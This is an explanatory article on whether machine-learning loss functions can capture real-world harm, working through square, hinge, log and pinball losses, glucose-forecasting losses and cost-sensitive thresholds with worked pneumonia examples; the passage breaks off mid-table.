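# Can Loss Functions Represent Real-World Harm?

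## Loss functions and the objection that they leave out harm

A loss function is a formula that assigns a penalty to each of a machine-learning model's predictions, according to how it compares with the truth. Developers train the model by adjusting it to make the average penalty over many examples as small as they can. They usually pick the formula from a short standard list, and the same one may be used for predicting house prices and screening for cancer. Kush Varshney, in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), objected that such formulas measure only the discrepancy between two values, whereas what matters in a hospital or on a road is whether people die or live worse lives. Whether anyone can write a loss function that represents this kind of harm is partly a technical question about what fits into a formula and what a model learns from it, and partly an ethical question about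 whose harm counts and how much.

### How a model learns from labelled examples

To build a classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, developers start with past images, each with a label that records whether the patient had pneumonia. The model is a function h with many adjustable numbers; it takes an image x and returns a prediction h(x). The loss function L takes that prediction and the true label y and returns a penalty, L(h(x), y). *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes training a neural network as finding the weights and biases (the adjustable numbers) that minimise the loss. The usual method, gradient descent, computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

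The developers care about patients the classifier has yet to meet. What they would like to minimise is therefore the expected loss, which goes by the name of risk:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

Here E stands for the average over every possible pair of image X and label Y, each pair counting in proportion to its probability. Nobody knows those probabilities. The developers have only their n labelled examples, so they compute the average loss on those, the empirical risk:

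R̂(h) = (1/n) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + L(h(x₂), y₂) + … + L(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

Choosing the model with the lowest value of R̂ is called empirical risk minimisation. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) describes the idea as replacing the unknown distribution with the sample and then minimising. The justification is that the empirical risk approaches the true risk as the number of examples grows. With few examples and a very flexible model, the model with the lowest empirical risk can do badly on new cases, so developers also limit the model's complexity or penalise it. "Risk" in this sense does not imply danger, since even a model that guesses film ratings badly has a high risk.

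Three losses recur in the debate about harm:

- Square loss is (h(x) − y)², the squared difference between the predicted and the true value.
- Hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·f), for a true class y of −1 or +1 and a model score f; it reaches zero only when the score falls on the correct side by a margin of at least 1.
- Binary loss, also called zero-one loss, is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one.

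Gradient descent cannot use binary loss, the seemingly natural choice for a classifier, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every classification the same. The loss therefore stays flat and gives no direction for improvement. *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, introduces hinge loss as an easier proxy to optimise, and *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) studies how far success on such a proxy carries over to binary loss. The three formulas push a model towards different kinds of answer, but they all use the same two inputs, the model's output and the true value.

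### Loss, metric, cost and harm

People use the word "error" for several different quantities. The training loss is the quantity that the algorithm minimises, and developers choose it partly because it suits the algorithm. An evaluation metric is the quantity they use to judge the finished model, normally on a test set of examples not used in training. The two are easy to confuse because the same formula can serve as both. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) gives mean squared error as the most frequent metric for linear regression and also as an example of an empirical risk, which is what training minimises. In other cases they differ, as when a developer trains on hinge loss and then reports the percentage of correct classifications.

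The consequences of a prediction depend on what somebody does about it. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) separates prediction from decision in the case of chest X-rays. The model turns an image into a probability of pneumonia, a further rule turns the probability into advice, and a utility function scores each piece of advice for each state of the patient's health. A predicted probability of 10% may lead to treatment under one rule and to discharge under another, although the training loss is the same. The scores could reflect the preferences of the doctors who use the advice, the hospital that buys the system or the software company that builds it. They can therefore accurately record what a hospital wants and still leave out part of what happens to the patient.

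Harm to the patient also depends on what happens after the prediction. Suppose the classifier clears two people who both have pneumonia. One has a doctor who distrusts the result, orders another test and starts treatment that evening. The other goes home and dies. The label, the prediction and the classifier's advice were the same in both cases, so a cost table with a single entry for "missed pneumonia" would assign them the same value.

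Autor and colleagues also give a numerical example of these differences. A false alarm inconveniences the patient, while a missed pneumonia may threaten the patient's life. They suppose that medical ethics makes the missed case 99 times as bad as the false alarm. This figure is a hypothetical judgement; they do not derive it from death rates or a survey of doctors. Pneumonia is rare in their training images, with a frequency of 0.003.

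At that rate, three of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia. An imaginary classifier that clears all 1,000 makes three errors, so its average binary loss is 0.003 and its accuracy is 99.7%. A second imaginary classifier finds all three cases but raises 50 false alarms, so its binary loss is 0.050 and its accuracy is 95%. Binary loss therefore ranks the classifier that never finds a case first. The 99-to-1 weighting, which counts a missed case as 99 false alarms, reverses the ranking without any change in the predictions, because the first classifier's total weighted loss is 3 × 99 = 297 and the second's is 50. Raising the alarm for everyone would still be worse than either, with a total of 997.

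### From Wagstaff's metrics to Varshney's losses

The objection was first about how researchers evaluated their models. *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) surveyed 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. Of the 148 papers that contained experiments, only one interpreted its results in the context of the field the data came from. Wagstaff also noted that many researchers had competed to build the best classifier for standard datasets of irises and mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

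She blamed this partly on abstract metrics such as accuracy, which leave out the details of a problem so that researchers can compare numbers across problems. She argued that this comparison is an illusion. An accuracy of 80% might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, but someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat may require 99% or more. She objected similarly to the area under the curve, a popular summary of a classifier's performance over all possible thresholds, because it gives false positives and false negatives equal weight and includes thresholds that nobody would use.

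Instead, Wagstaff asked researchers to measure "dollars saved, lives preserved, time conserved, effort reduced, quality of living increased". These measures can show a method's value in different fields without a common percentage. For example, the same method might bring a tyre business an extra $10,000 a year and spare 300 people an unnecessary operation. One of her model cases was a system by Warrick and colleagues for detecting oxygen deprivation in babies during birth. It could have caught half of the cases early enough for doctors to intervene, with a false positive rate of 7.5%. These figures are detection rates, whereas Wagstaff wanted to count outcomes such as brain injuries avoided. That number would have to come from clinical use, and the team was still working on clinical trials at the time.

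Wagstaff mainly criticized how researchers pick problems and report results, though she hoped that better metrics would eventually influence training objectives. Varshney, an engineer at IBM, cited her and applied the point to the training loss itself. He called the standard losses "abstract distortions between true and predicted values" and contrasted them with application-specific quantities such as loss of life or loss of quality of life. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, changed the phrase to "abstract measures of distance" and kept the argument. Both papers give only the squared difference as an example, but the argument also applies to hinge and binary loss because those formulas, too, contain nothing about the consequences of a mistake.

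People who certify safety-critical systems have made the same complaint. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that the usual losses do not distinguish misclassifications by their effect on safety. If a car's vision system misses a pedestrian, someone may be injured, which the paper rates as catastrophic. If it detects a pedestrian who is not there, the car may brake hard unnecessarily, which is serious but a grade lower.

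The complaint is more serious for losses than for metrics, because a poor loss shapes the model itself, while a poor metric misleads the people who read it. But it also faces a reply that Wagstaff did not have to answer. A loss need not resemble harm if it is used only to produce good probabilities, because a doctor or a decision rule can weigh the harms later. In the framework of Autor and colleagues, success depends on the whole system, so a loss that contains no human values may still be part of a system that serves them well. Even if Varshney describes the standard losses correctly, it does not follow that models trained on them must be unsafe.

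### The definition of safety behind the objection

Varshney drew on safety engineering to say when a wrong prediction becomes a harm. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) had collected 24 principles that engineers use, such as safety reserves and fail-safe mechanisms, and argued that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps to explain them. Varshney took from their work a definition of safety as reducing risk and epistemic uncertainty about unwanted outcomes that are severe enough to count as harmful.

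Outcomes have costs, such as a degree of illness, that society can measure, though sometimes with difficulty. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only when its cost exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty exists when the probabilities are unknown or only partly known because we lack knowledge that someone could in principle obtain.

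The risk half of this definition has almost the same form as expected loss in machine learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines is now the expected severity of an accident, a usage that the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 brought into risk analysis. If severity is measured in deaths, the risk of an accident is the statistically expected number of deaths. R(h) is also an expected value, and it would be risk in the safety engineer's sense if L measured harm. The white paper on certified systems reports a remedy of this kind, which is to assume a function that gives the harm of a wrong prediction in its context, put it in the loss, and call the model safe if it minimises the expected harm.

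*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives an example of why a low expected harm may not be enough. A shipbuilder has a convincing plan for an unsinkable boat, and a probabilistic analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1,000 million for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the outcome would then be disastrous. It is hard to see how a calculation could accurately account for the possibility that it is itself wrong. Some decision theorists would answer that one can give that possibility a probability like any other. Varshney acknowledges their position but keeps the distinction, so his definition has a second requirement that a low expected harm cannot meet.

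### Three claims inside the objection

Given this definition, Varshney's objection separates into claims that need different answers. One is that a standard loss takes only the prediction and the truth as inputs. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, Varshney gave the example of a spam filter. Blocking an urgent message from one's boss does more harm than blocking a trivial one, yet a typical loss assigns both errors the same value. It would also assign the same value to missing pneumonia in a frail patient of eighty and in a healthy patient of twenty-five.

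This is true of the usual formulas but not of loss functions in general. A loss written as L(x, h(x), y) lets the penalty depend on the case x as well, and Varshney and Alemzadeh use this form when they compare the risk of harm between groups of people. Varshney thinks practitioners should try to encode society's values in the loss, so he is asking for a different loss rather than rejecting loss functions altogether. Finding those values is the hard part. For surgical robots and self-driving cars, Varshney and Alemzadeh consider it nearly impossible even to list all the outcomes, let alone ask people how bad each would be. They suggest learning about severity from records of past accidents, and for surgical robots they drew on 14 years of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration.

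Another claim is that loss functions don't show how severe an error is, because they don't mark the point at which it stops being a nuisance and starts to injure someone. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. Under square loss, a hundred predictions that are each wrong by one day add up to the same total as a single prediction that is wrong by ten days, and nothing in the formula marks where injury begins. The 99-to-1 ratio doesn't mark it either. It counts a missed pneumonia as equal to 99 false alarms, but the ratio could be the same if both errors were trivial.

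Varshney places medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing above the threshold, where developers must reduce uncertainty as well as risk. He places choosing a news story for a web page below it, where he considers minimising the average loss sufficient. He gives no figure for the threshold, and public attitudes don't suggest a single one. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that society tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles but only tens in commercial aircraft. Some of their sorting is also open to dispute. A person who sees an advertisement for a lower-paid job instead of a better one may end up with a worse life, but they decline to treat this as a safety issue because the consequence is delayed and hypothetical. Someone who cares about loss of quality of life, which is Varshney's own phrase, could reasonably count it.

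The remaining claim is about averages. Empirical risk is the average loss over past examples, so it is a poor guide to cases those examples do not cover. The X-rays may come from a hospital whose patients differ from those the classifier will be used on, or they may not include a rare form of the disease. Even a model with the lowest possible expected loss can do much worse than its average on the few patients from one clinic.

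Weighting errors more accurately does not fix this, because the problem comes from the averaging and the sample. A loss that counted deaths would still be an average over the images the developers happened to have. If none of those images shows a particular form of pneumonia, the classifier's errors on that form add nothing to the empirical risk, whether a missed case is weighted 99 or 99,000.

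## What square, hinge and binary loss record about an error

Even if the developers had enough X-rays to remove any gaps in the sample, the choice of loss would still affect the answer a doctor gets from the pneumonia classifier, because many X-rays are ambiguous. Of 1,000 patients whose X-rays look the same, perhaps 200 have pneumonia. The classifier has to give the same answer for all 1,000, and training pushes it towards the answer with the lowest average penalty.

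Let η (the Greek letter eta) stand for the probability that a patient with a given image is ill, which is 0.20 in this group. The expected loss of an answer is

η × (its loss if the patient is ill) + (1 − η) × (its loss if the patient is healthy)

A perfectly trained model would give the answer that makes this sum smallest.

### The best answer under each loss

For square loss, let the label be 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one, and let the model output a number p between 0 and 1. The expected loss is

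η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η)

The model cannot change η(1 − η), which comes from the ambiguity of the image. The other term is zero only when p = η, so the best answer for this group is 0.20, the true probability.

Binary loss allows only two answers. "Ill" is wrong with probability 1 − η and "healthy" with probability η. In this group their expected losses are 0.80 and 0.20, so "healthy" is the better answer, as it is whenever η is below one half.

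Hinge loss uses the labels +1 for ill and −1 for healthy, and the model outputs a score f. For scores between −1 and 1, the expected loss works out as

η(1 − f) + (1 − η)(1 + f) = 1 + (1 − 2η)f

This is a straight line. When η is below one half, the line slopes upwards, so its lowest point is at the left end, f = −1. Going further left doesn't help, because the loss on healthy patients is already zero there and the loss on ill patients keeps growing. At η = 0.20, a score of −1 has an expected loss of 0.40, while a more cautious score of −0.6 has 0.64. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) derives the general rule that the best score is −1 when illness is less likely than not, and +1 when it is more likely.

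A second group of patients has images that imply a probability of only 0.02. Square loss leads to the answer 0.02 for this group and 0.20 for the first, but binary loss leads to "healthy" for both groups and hinge loss to −1 for both. Yet if a missed pneumonia is as bad as 99 false alarms, a doctor should treat both groups as ill, because treatment is then worthwhile above a probability of 1%. Among 100 patients at 0.02, clearing everyone misses two cases, which is as bad as 198 false alarms, while raising the alarm for everyone causes only 98.

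Binary and hinge loss therefore fix the decision threshold at one half, as though a miss and a false alarm were equally bad. A doctor who disagrees cannot correct this afterwards, because a patient with a 0.02 probability of disease and a patient with a 0.001 probability both receive "healthy". If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, only the first patient needs treatment. In practice, models trained on hinge loss give a range of scores, because they are not flexible enough to output exactly −1 or +1 for every image. These scores may rank patients usefully, but nothing in hinge loss makes them match probabilities.

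### Log loss and other proper losses

Most neural-network classifiers use neither hinge nor binary loss. De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020), in *Integration of Clinical Criteria into the Training of Deep Models*, name cross-entropy as the most used loss for classification and mean squared error as the most used for predicting quantities. Cross-entropy is the average log loss across predictions. The log loss for one prediction is −log of the probability the model gave to the true class. If a model gave an ill patient a 0.20 probability of being ill, the penalty is −log 0.20, or about 1.61 with natural logarithms.

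The expected log loss is −η log p − (1 − η) log(1 − p). Its slope is −η/p + (1 − η)/(1 − p), which is zero exactly when p = η, so log loss has the same best prediction as square loss.

Statisticians call a loss proper if reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher one. Square loss and log loss are both strictly proper. Replacing the squared difference between label and probability with the absolute difference, |y − p|, makes the loss improper. If the true probability is η, the expected loss becomes η + (1 − 2η)p, which for η = 0.20 is lowest at p = 0. A model that predicted the true 0.20 would have an expected loss of 0.32, while one that predicted the patient was certainly healthy would have an expected loss of 0.20.

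The reply to Varshney that a loss need not resemble harm if it produces good probabilities relies on properness. It also assumes that models reach the best report, which a proper loss identifies. Real models fall short of it, and the loss then ranks their errors by its own measure. Suppose one model gives 0.40 to the patients whose true probability is 0.20. At 99 to 1 the decision stays the same, because both numbers are far above the threshold of 0.01. Another model gives 0.005 to the patients at 0.02, so they are all sent home. The expected square loss rises by (p − η)², which is 0.04 for the harmless mistake and 0.000225 for the dangerous one, so the harmless mistake counts as about 178 times as bad. Under log loss it still counts as about seven times as bad.

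Log loss differs from square loss mainly in how it treats confident errors. If a model gives an ill patient a 0.02 probability of illness, the square loss is 0.96 and the log loss is 3.91. If it gives 0.0001, the square loss rises only to 0.9998, while the log loss rises to 9.21. The log loss is also 9.21 when a healthy patient receives a probability of 0.9999, because it depends only on the probability the model gave to the true outcome, not on whether the error was a missed illness or a false alarm.

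### Calibrated probabilities

A doctor who applies a threshold of 1% needs the model's probabilities to be calibrated, which means that they match observed frequencies. Of all the patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 20% probability of illness, about 20% turn out to be ill. A model that reported the true η for every image would be calibrated, so proper losses encourage calibration. They do not guarantee it for a model trained on limited data, and Autor and colleagues list recalibration, an adjustment of the finished model's outputs, among the steps that may follow training.

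A model can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones. If half of a hospital's patients have a 0.20 probability of being ill and the other half have a 0.02 probability, a model that gives everyone 0.11 is perfectly calibrated, since 11% of them are ill. Its average square loss is 0.0979, against 0.0898 for a model that gives each group its true probability. Square loss therefore depends on how well a model separates the groups as well as on its calibration, though the difference here is small.

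### What a surrogate loss guarantees

Gradient descent cannot use binary loss, and Bartlett and colleagues point out that for many families of classifiers, finding the one with the lowest average binary loss is computationally intractable. Developers therefore train on an easier loss, called a surrogate, such as hinge loss. Hinge loss is convex, so its graph never rises and then falls. When the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, the average loss is also convex in the weights, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will not get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest. Neural networks lack this advantage because their scores depend on the weights in a more complicated way, but training them still requires a loss with a usable slope.

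Training on a surrogate is useful only if minimizing its expected loss also minimizes expected binary loss. Bartlett and colleagues prove that it does under a weak condition, which they call classification-calibration. A surrogate meets the condition if, for every η other than one half, forcing the score to have the wrong sign raises the lowest achievable expected surrogate loss. Despite its name, the condition concerns only the sign of the score, and hinge loss meets it without producing calibrated probabilities.

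A convex surrogate is classification-calibrated exactly when it has a single slope at a score of zero and that slope is downward. Bartlett and colleagues give a reasonable-looking formula that fails this condition. It falls steadily as the score on the correct side grows, but it has a kink at zero. The best score under this formula is exactly zero for every patient whose probability is between one third and two thirds, so it leaves all these patients unclassified.

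Their main theorem relates two shortfalls. Let the excess binary risk be the amount by which a classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest achievable rate, and define the excess surrogate risk in the same way. Then

ψ(excess binary risk) ≤ excess surrogate risk

where ψ is a function that depends on the surrogate. For hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ. If a model's average hinge loss is within 0.01 of the minimum, its error rate is therefore within one percentage point of the best possible. For the square of hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ², so the same shortfall of 0.01 guarantees only that the error rate is within ten points of the best.

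The squared version has the compensating advantage that η can be calculated from its best score, 2η − 1. Hinge loss discards this probability, but developers can keep it by using a different convex surrogate.

| Loss | Best output at η = 0.20 | Best output at η = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary loss | "healthy" | "healthy" |
| Hinge loss | −1 | −1 |
| Squared hinge loss | −0.6 | −0.96 |
| Square loss on a probability | 0.20 | 0.02 |
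| Log loss | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The theorem holds for any distribution of patients and any score function, including a neural network. It covers only the error from using a surrogate loss. Having too few examples or too limited a family of classifiers adds further error.

More importantly for the debate about harm, the guarantee covers only binary loss. In the imaginary hospital, where no patient's probability is above 0.20, the classifier with the lowest possible binary loss clears everyone. If a missed case is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, this classifier does about twelve times as much harm as one that raises the alarm for everyone. Perfectly minimizing the surrogate therefore leads to the more harmful classifier here, even though the theorem holds.

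### When the prediction is a number

Square loss causes a different problem for the many medical models that predict a quantity. If such a model predicts a, its expected square loss is (a − m)² plus a constant, where m is the mean of the possible outcomes. The prediction with the lowest expected loss is therefore the mean, which may be a value that rarely occurs.

Blood glucose is a good example because the danger lies at the extremes. People with type 1 diabetes rely on insulin from injections or pumps, and a glucose forecast half an hour ahead could warn them in time to eat something. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) gives the usual limits of 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), below which glucose is low, and 180, above which it is high. A severe low can cause confusion, a seizure, coma or death. Most damage from high glucose builds up over years in the eyes, kidneys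 and nerves, but extreme highs can also be life-threatening.

Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of falling to 55, which is dangerously low, and an 80% chance of staying at 105. A model trained on square loss forecasts the mean, 95, which looks safe and hides the risk.

Square loss also does not depend on where on the scale an error occurs. Predicting 110 for a true glucose reading of 60 incurs a penalty of 50² = 2,500, and so does predicting 300 for a reading of 250. In the first case the patient believes that all is well when their glucose is dangerously low, while in the second they correctly learn that it is high. *GlucoSense*, a recent system for assessing diabetes risk, trains its glucose model on mean squared error because it penalises large deviations strongly, but larger deviations are not always more dangerous. Predicting 320 for a reading of 250 adds 4,900 to the loss, nearly twice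 as much as failing to detect the low reading of 60.

### Pinball loss

One repair is to penalise overestimates and underestimates differently. Pinball loss does this with a number τ (tau) between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. For a true value y and a prediction a, the loss is

- τ(y − a) if the prediction is too low or exactly right
- (1 − τ)(a − y) if the prediction is too high

With τ = 0.1, each unit of overestimation adds 0.9 to the loss and each unit of underestimation adds 0.1.

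The best prediction under this loss is a quantile, the value below which a given share of outcomes falls. Raising the prediction slightly reduces the loss by τ per unit for every outcome above it and increases the loss by 1 − τ per unit for every outcome below it. These changes balance when a share τ of outcomes lies below the prediction. At τ = 0.5 the result is the median, and at τ = 0.1 it is a value the patient will stay above about nine times out of ten. For the patient who may fall to 55, predicting 55 at τ = 0.1 has an expected pinball loss of 4, compared with 8 for predicting the mean of 95, so the model now forecasts the low.

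Pinball loss does this by favoring low predictions at every glucose level. Predicting 110 for a reading of 60 gives a loss of 45, and so does predicting 300 for a reading of 250, so the two errors that square loss scored equally are still equal. Missed highs also add little loss, with a prediction of 150 for a reading of 250 adding only 10. Pinball loss can account for the direction of an error, but a loss for glucose predictions must also depend on the level at which the error occurs.

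### Losses designed for glucose

Diabetes researchers have had a description of which errors matter since 1987, when the Clarke error grid was published. The grid plots true glucose readings against measured or predicted ones and divides the plot into zones according to how a patient would be treated. *FedGlu* (Dave, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) summarises the zones: A holds predictions within 20% of the truth; B, larger errors that would not lead to inappropriate treatment; C, errors that would lead to unnecessary treatment; D, dangerous failures to detect low or high glucose; and E, errors that would confuse low with high. Predicting 110 for a reading of 60 falls in D, while predicting 300 for a reading of 250 is off by exactly 20%, at the edge of A. A newer grid from the Diabetes Technology Society labels its five zones by clinical risk, from "no" to "extreme". *Uncertainty quantification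 in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) uses this grid to evaluate its models.

*A Glucose-Specific Metric to Assess Predictors and Identify Models* (Del Favero, Facchinetti and Cobelli, 2012) turns the idea of the grid into a loss by modifying squared error with a penalty that grows when a model overestimates low glucose or underestimates high glucose. The new loss has no local minima, so it keeps the mathematical convenience of square loss. In a comparison of two real series of predictions, the clinically worse series had the lower mean squared error, but the safer one scored better on the new metric. Models fitted with the new loss were also more accurate at extreme glucose levels, though De Bois and colleagues caution that this evaluation used virtual patients and fairly simple models.

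Dave and colleagues took a similar approach and tested it on real patients. Their loss is the squared error when the true reading Y is between 70 and 180. Outside this range, it adds a penalty based on |Y − Ŷ| × (Y − 125)², where Ŷ is the prediction and 125 is the midpoint of the normal range. They multiply this penalty by α for lows and by 1 − α for highs, and they tune α.

The choice of α determines which error has the larger loss. With α = 1, which Dave and colleagues used for the model trained on all patients together, predicting 110 for a reading of 60 has a loss of 213,750, and predicting 300 for a reading of 250 has a loss of 2,500. With α = 0.5, the losses are 108,125 and 393,125. The error on the high reading then counts more than three times as much as the missed low, because 250 is further from 125 than 60 is. Dave and colleagues chose the setting that most reduced prediction errors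 in the low and high ranges of the training data, and did not derive it from what happened to patients.

Even so, the loss greatly reduced the share of predictions in zones D and E. Among 113 patients at Texas Children's Hospital, that share fell from 2.07% with mean squared error to 0.51%, and among 12 people in a public dataset from Ohio, it fell from 2.06% to 0.38%. Unnecessary-treatment errors rose slightly, from 0.09% to 0.13% in Texas, and the overall root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) increased. One would expect these results if square loss had improved accuracy in the safe range by allowing more errors in the dangerous one.

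De Bois and colleagues added a penalty for mistakes about how fast glucose is rising or falling. In one of their two datasets, which covered six people with type 2 diabetes, the share of clinically accurate predictions during lows rose from 40.9% to 64.8%, while the root mean squared error rose from 19.9 to 21.2 mg/dL. When they removed the term that rewards accuracy in the clinically safe zones, the share reached 88.0%, but the error rose to 40.7 mg/dL, and on average that model did worse than repeating the last known reading. An older type of model, trained without the clinical loss, was clinically accurate for 69.4% of predictions during lows, higher than the 64.8% achieved with the full loss. With six patients and large differences between them, none of these percentages is precise.

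Tests by outside researchers are rarer. *Glycemic-Aware and Architecture-Agnostic Training Framework for Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2025) introduced a training method called GLIMMER and reported better forecasts and detection of abnormal glucose on two datasets. Namazi and Shakeri then applied the GLIMMER loss to a different model and tested it on four groups of clinical-trial patients. They measured the share of low-glucose episodes that the model warned of at least 15 minutes ahead, with the alarm set to target two false alarms per patient per day. Among children under six, the share rose from 38.9% to 48.2%. In the other groups it rose by one to three percentage points. Average accuracy improved in some groups and worsened in others. Even among the young children, the share barely improved for episodes that began soon after a dose of insulin (22.8% against 22.9%).

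The same tests show that average error can be a misleading guide to choosing a safe model. In the largest group, a recurrent neural network had the lowest root mean squared error, 24.1 mg/dL, and gave timely warning of 79.3% of lows. A simple linear model had a larger error, 26.4 mg/dL, but gave timely warning of 85.5%.

Namazi and Shakeri also found a failure that heavier penalties for lows would probably not fix. They used a simulator to test how well the models predicted the effect of changing a patient's background insulin. Several predicted the wrong direction of glucose change in more than 90% of cases. Insulin pumps deliver more when glucose is high or rising, so a model can learn from past records that more insulin goes with higher glucose. Its forecasts may still fit those records well, because the loss compares them only with the glucose levels that followed the dose the patient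 received.

### Where the weights come from

Once developers stop using square loss, they have to decide how much worse one error is than another, and glucose researchers have made opposite choices. *Development and validation of an AI-driven blood glucose prediction system for pilots* counts each low reading ten times, partly because lows are scarce in the data and partly because they are so dangerous in the cockpit. *Time-Aware Multimodal Sensor Fusion for Blood Glucose Forecasting in Non-Diabetic Adults* doubles the penalty for underestimating readings above 160, on the view that missed highs matter more. Both choices may be right for their users, since dangerous lows are a smaller concern for people without diabetes.

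The weights can also mix up danger and rarity. *An AI-based module for interstitial glucose forecasting enabling a "Do-It-Yourself" application* weights each range of readings by the inverse of how often it occurs in that patient, then multiplies the weight for lows by 2 and the weight for highs by 1.1, values the developers describe as "obtained heuristically". For a patient with 2% of readings low and 60% in the target range, a low counts 60 times as much as a normal reading, with a factor of 30 from rarity and a factor of 2 from danger. If the patient had twice as many lows, each would count half as much, although it would be no less dangerous.

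## Giving different errors different costs

The glucose researchers wrote their judgements about danger into training formulas, where they are hard to separate from corrections for rare readings. When a prediction leads to a choice between a few actions, developers can state these judgements openly in a cost matrix, a table that lists the cost of each action in each true state of the world. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) worked out how to use the table to choose actions. He mentions that the costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness instead of money.

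With the 99-to-1 ratio from Autor and colleagues, the table for the pneumonia classifier is:

| | Patient is healthy | Patient is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 1 (false alarm) | 0 |
| Don't treat | 0 | 99 (missed case) |

### From costs to a threshold

Elkan's rule is to take the action with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, C_FP the cost of a false positive (treating a healthy patient) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (failing to treat an ill one). If correct decisions cost nothing, treating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it is a mistake only when the patient is healthy. Not treating has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Treating is therefore at least as good when

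(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Moving the terms with p to one side gives the decision threshold:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

When the two errors are weighted 99 to 1, the threshold is 1/100, the 1% used so far for the pneumonia patients. When they are weighted equally, the threshold is one half, as in binary loss.

With a threshold of 1%, a doctor treats many patients who are probably healthy. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. The disease's prevalence affects each patient's probability of having it, but the threshold depends only on the costs.

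The rule also assumes that p is correct. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that, given enough data, applying the threshold to a fitted model's probabilities is the best policy if the model can represent the true probabilities. If it can't, the policy may not be the best.

### Which numbers in the table matter

The zeros in the table look unrealistic, since an ill patient who receives treatment still has side effects and days in hospital. Suppose instead that treatment costs 1 for anyone who receives it, and that untreated pneumonia costs 100:

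| | Patient is healthy | Patient is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 1 | 1 |
| Don't treat | 0 | 100 |

Treating now costs 1 for certain and not treating has an expected cost of 100p, so the threshold is still 0.01. The new table is the old one with 1 added to both entries for an ill patient. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) points out that adding a constant to a column like this never changes a decision, because an ill patient incurs the extra cost whatever the doctor does. Multiplying the whole table by a positive number doesn't change any decision either, because it only changes the unit.

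This means that in a table with two actions and two states, the threshold depends only on one ratio. The ratio compares how much worse it is to treat a healthy patient than to leave them alone with how much worse it is to leave an ill patient alone than to treat them. Adding a constant to a row does change the threshold, because the doctor can avoid that cost by choosing the other action. For example, adding 5 to both entries for treating in the first table would make them 6 and 5, and raise the threshold from 1% to 6%.

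Constants that don't affect decisions can still distort total costs. Elkan's example is the German credit dataset, a public collection of loan applications that came with its own cost table. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same entry. He imagines a bank that has each of the four outcomes once. It gains 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, so it loses 4 overall. If it had made four loans that were all repaid, it would have gained 4. The real difference is 8, but the table gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

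Even so, the faulty table leads to the right decisions. A consistent table would have 0 for both refusals, 5 for a default and −1 for a repaid loan. Adding 1 to both entries in the column for customers who would repay gives the published table, and under either table the bank should refuse applicants whose probability of default is above one in six. The totals are wrong because Elkan's two scenarios contain different numbers of customers who would repay. Similarly, a hospital could use either pneumonia table to choose treatments or to compare two classifiers on the same patients. But it could not use the first table to compare the total harm in two towns with different numbers of ill people, because that table leaves out the harm ill people suffer even when they are treated.

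### Harms that fit in a table, and some that don't

Cost tables address part of Varshney's objection. Their entries can be deaths, weeks of illness or any other harm, as long as the action and the true state determine the expected harm, and the harms from separate decisions can be added together. Developers would still have to find the figures, but no mathematical obstacle prevents them from scoring a classifier by the deaths it causes.

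Harms do not simply add up when one patient's treatment affects another's. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes independent decisions from decisions that share a fixed quota, such as the allocation of intensive care beds. Admitting someone who doesn't need a bed wastes some staff time if the ward is half empty, but may deprive another patient of care if only one bed is left. The harm from a false alarm then depends on who else is waiting, which a table with a single entry for false alarms cannot represent. A hospital short of beds needs to rank its patients, because a fixed threshold might admit more people than it has beds for.

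### Two classifiers, 1,000 patients

When decisions are independent, a hospital can compare classifiers by the total cost of their errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. Model A misses 5 of them and raises no false alarms, while Model B misses none but raises 200.

| | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost at 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 0 | 99.5% | 495 |
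| Model B | 0 | 200 | 80% | 200 |
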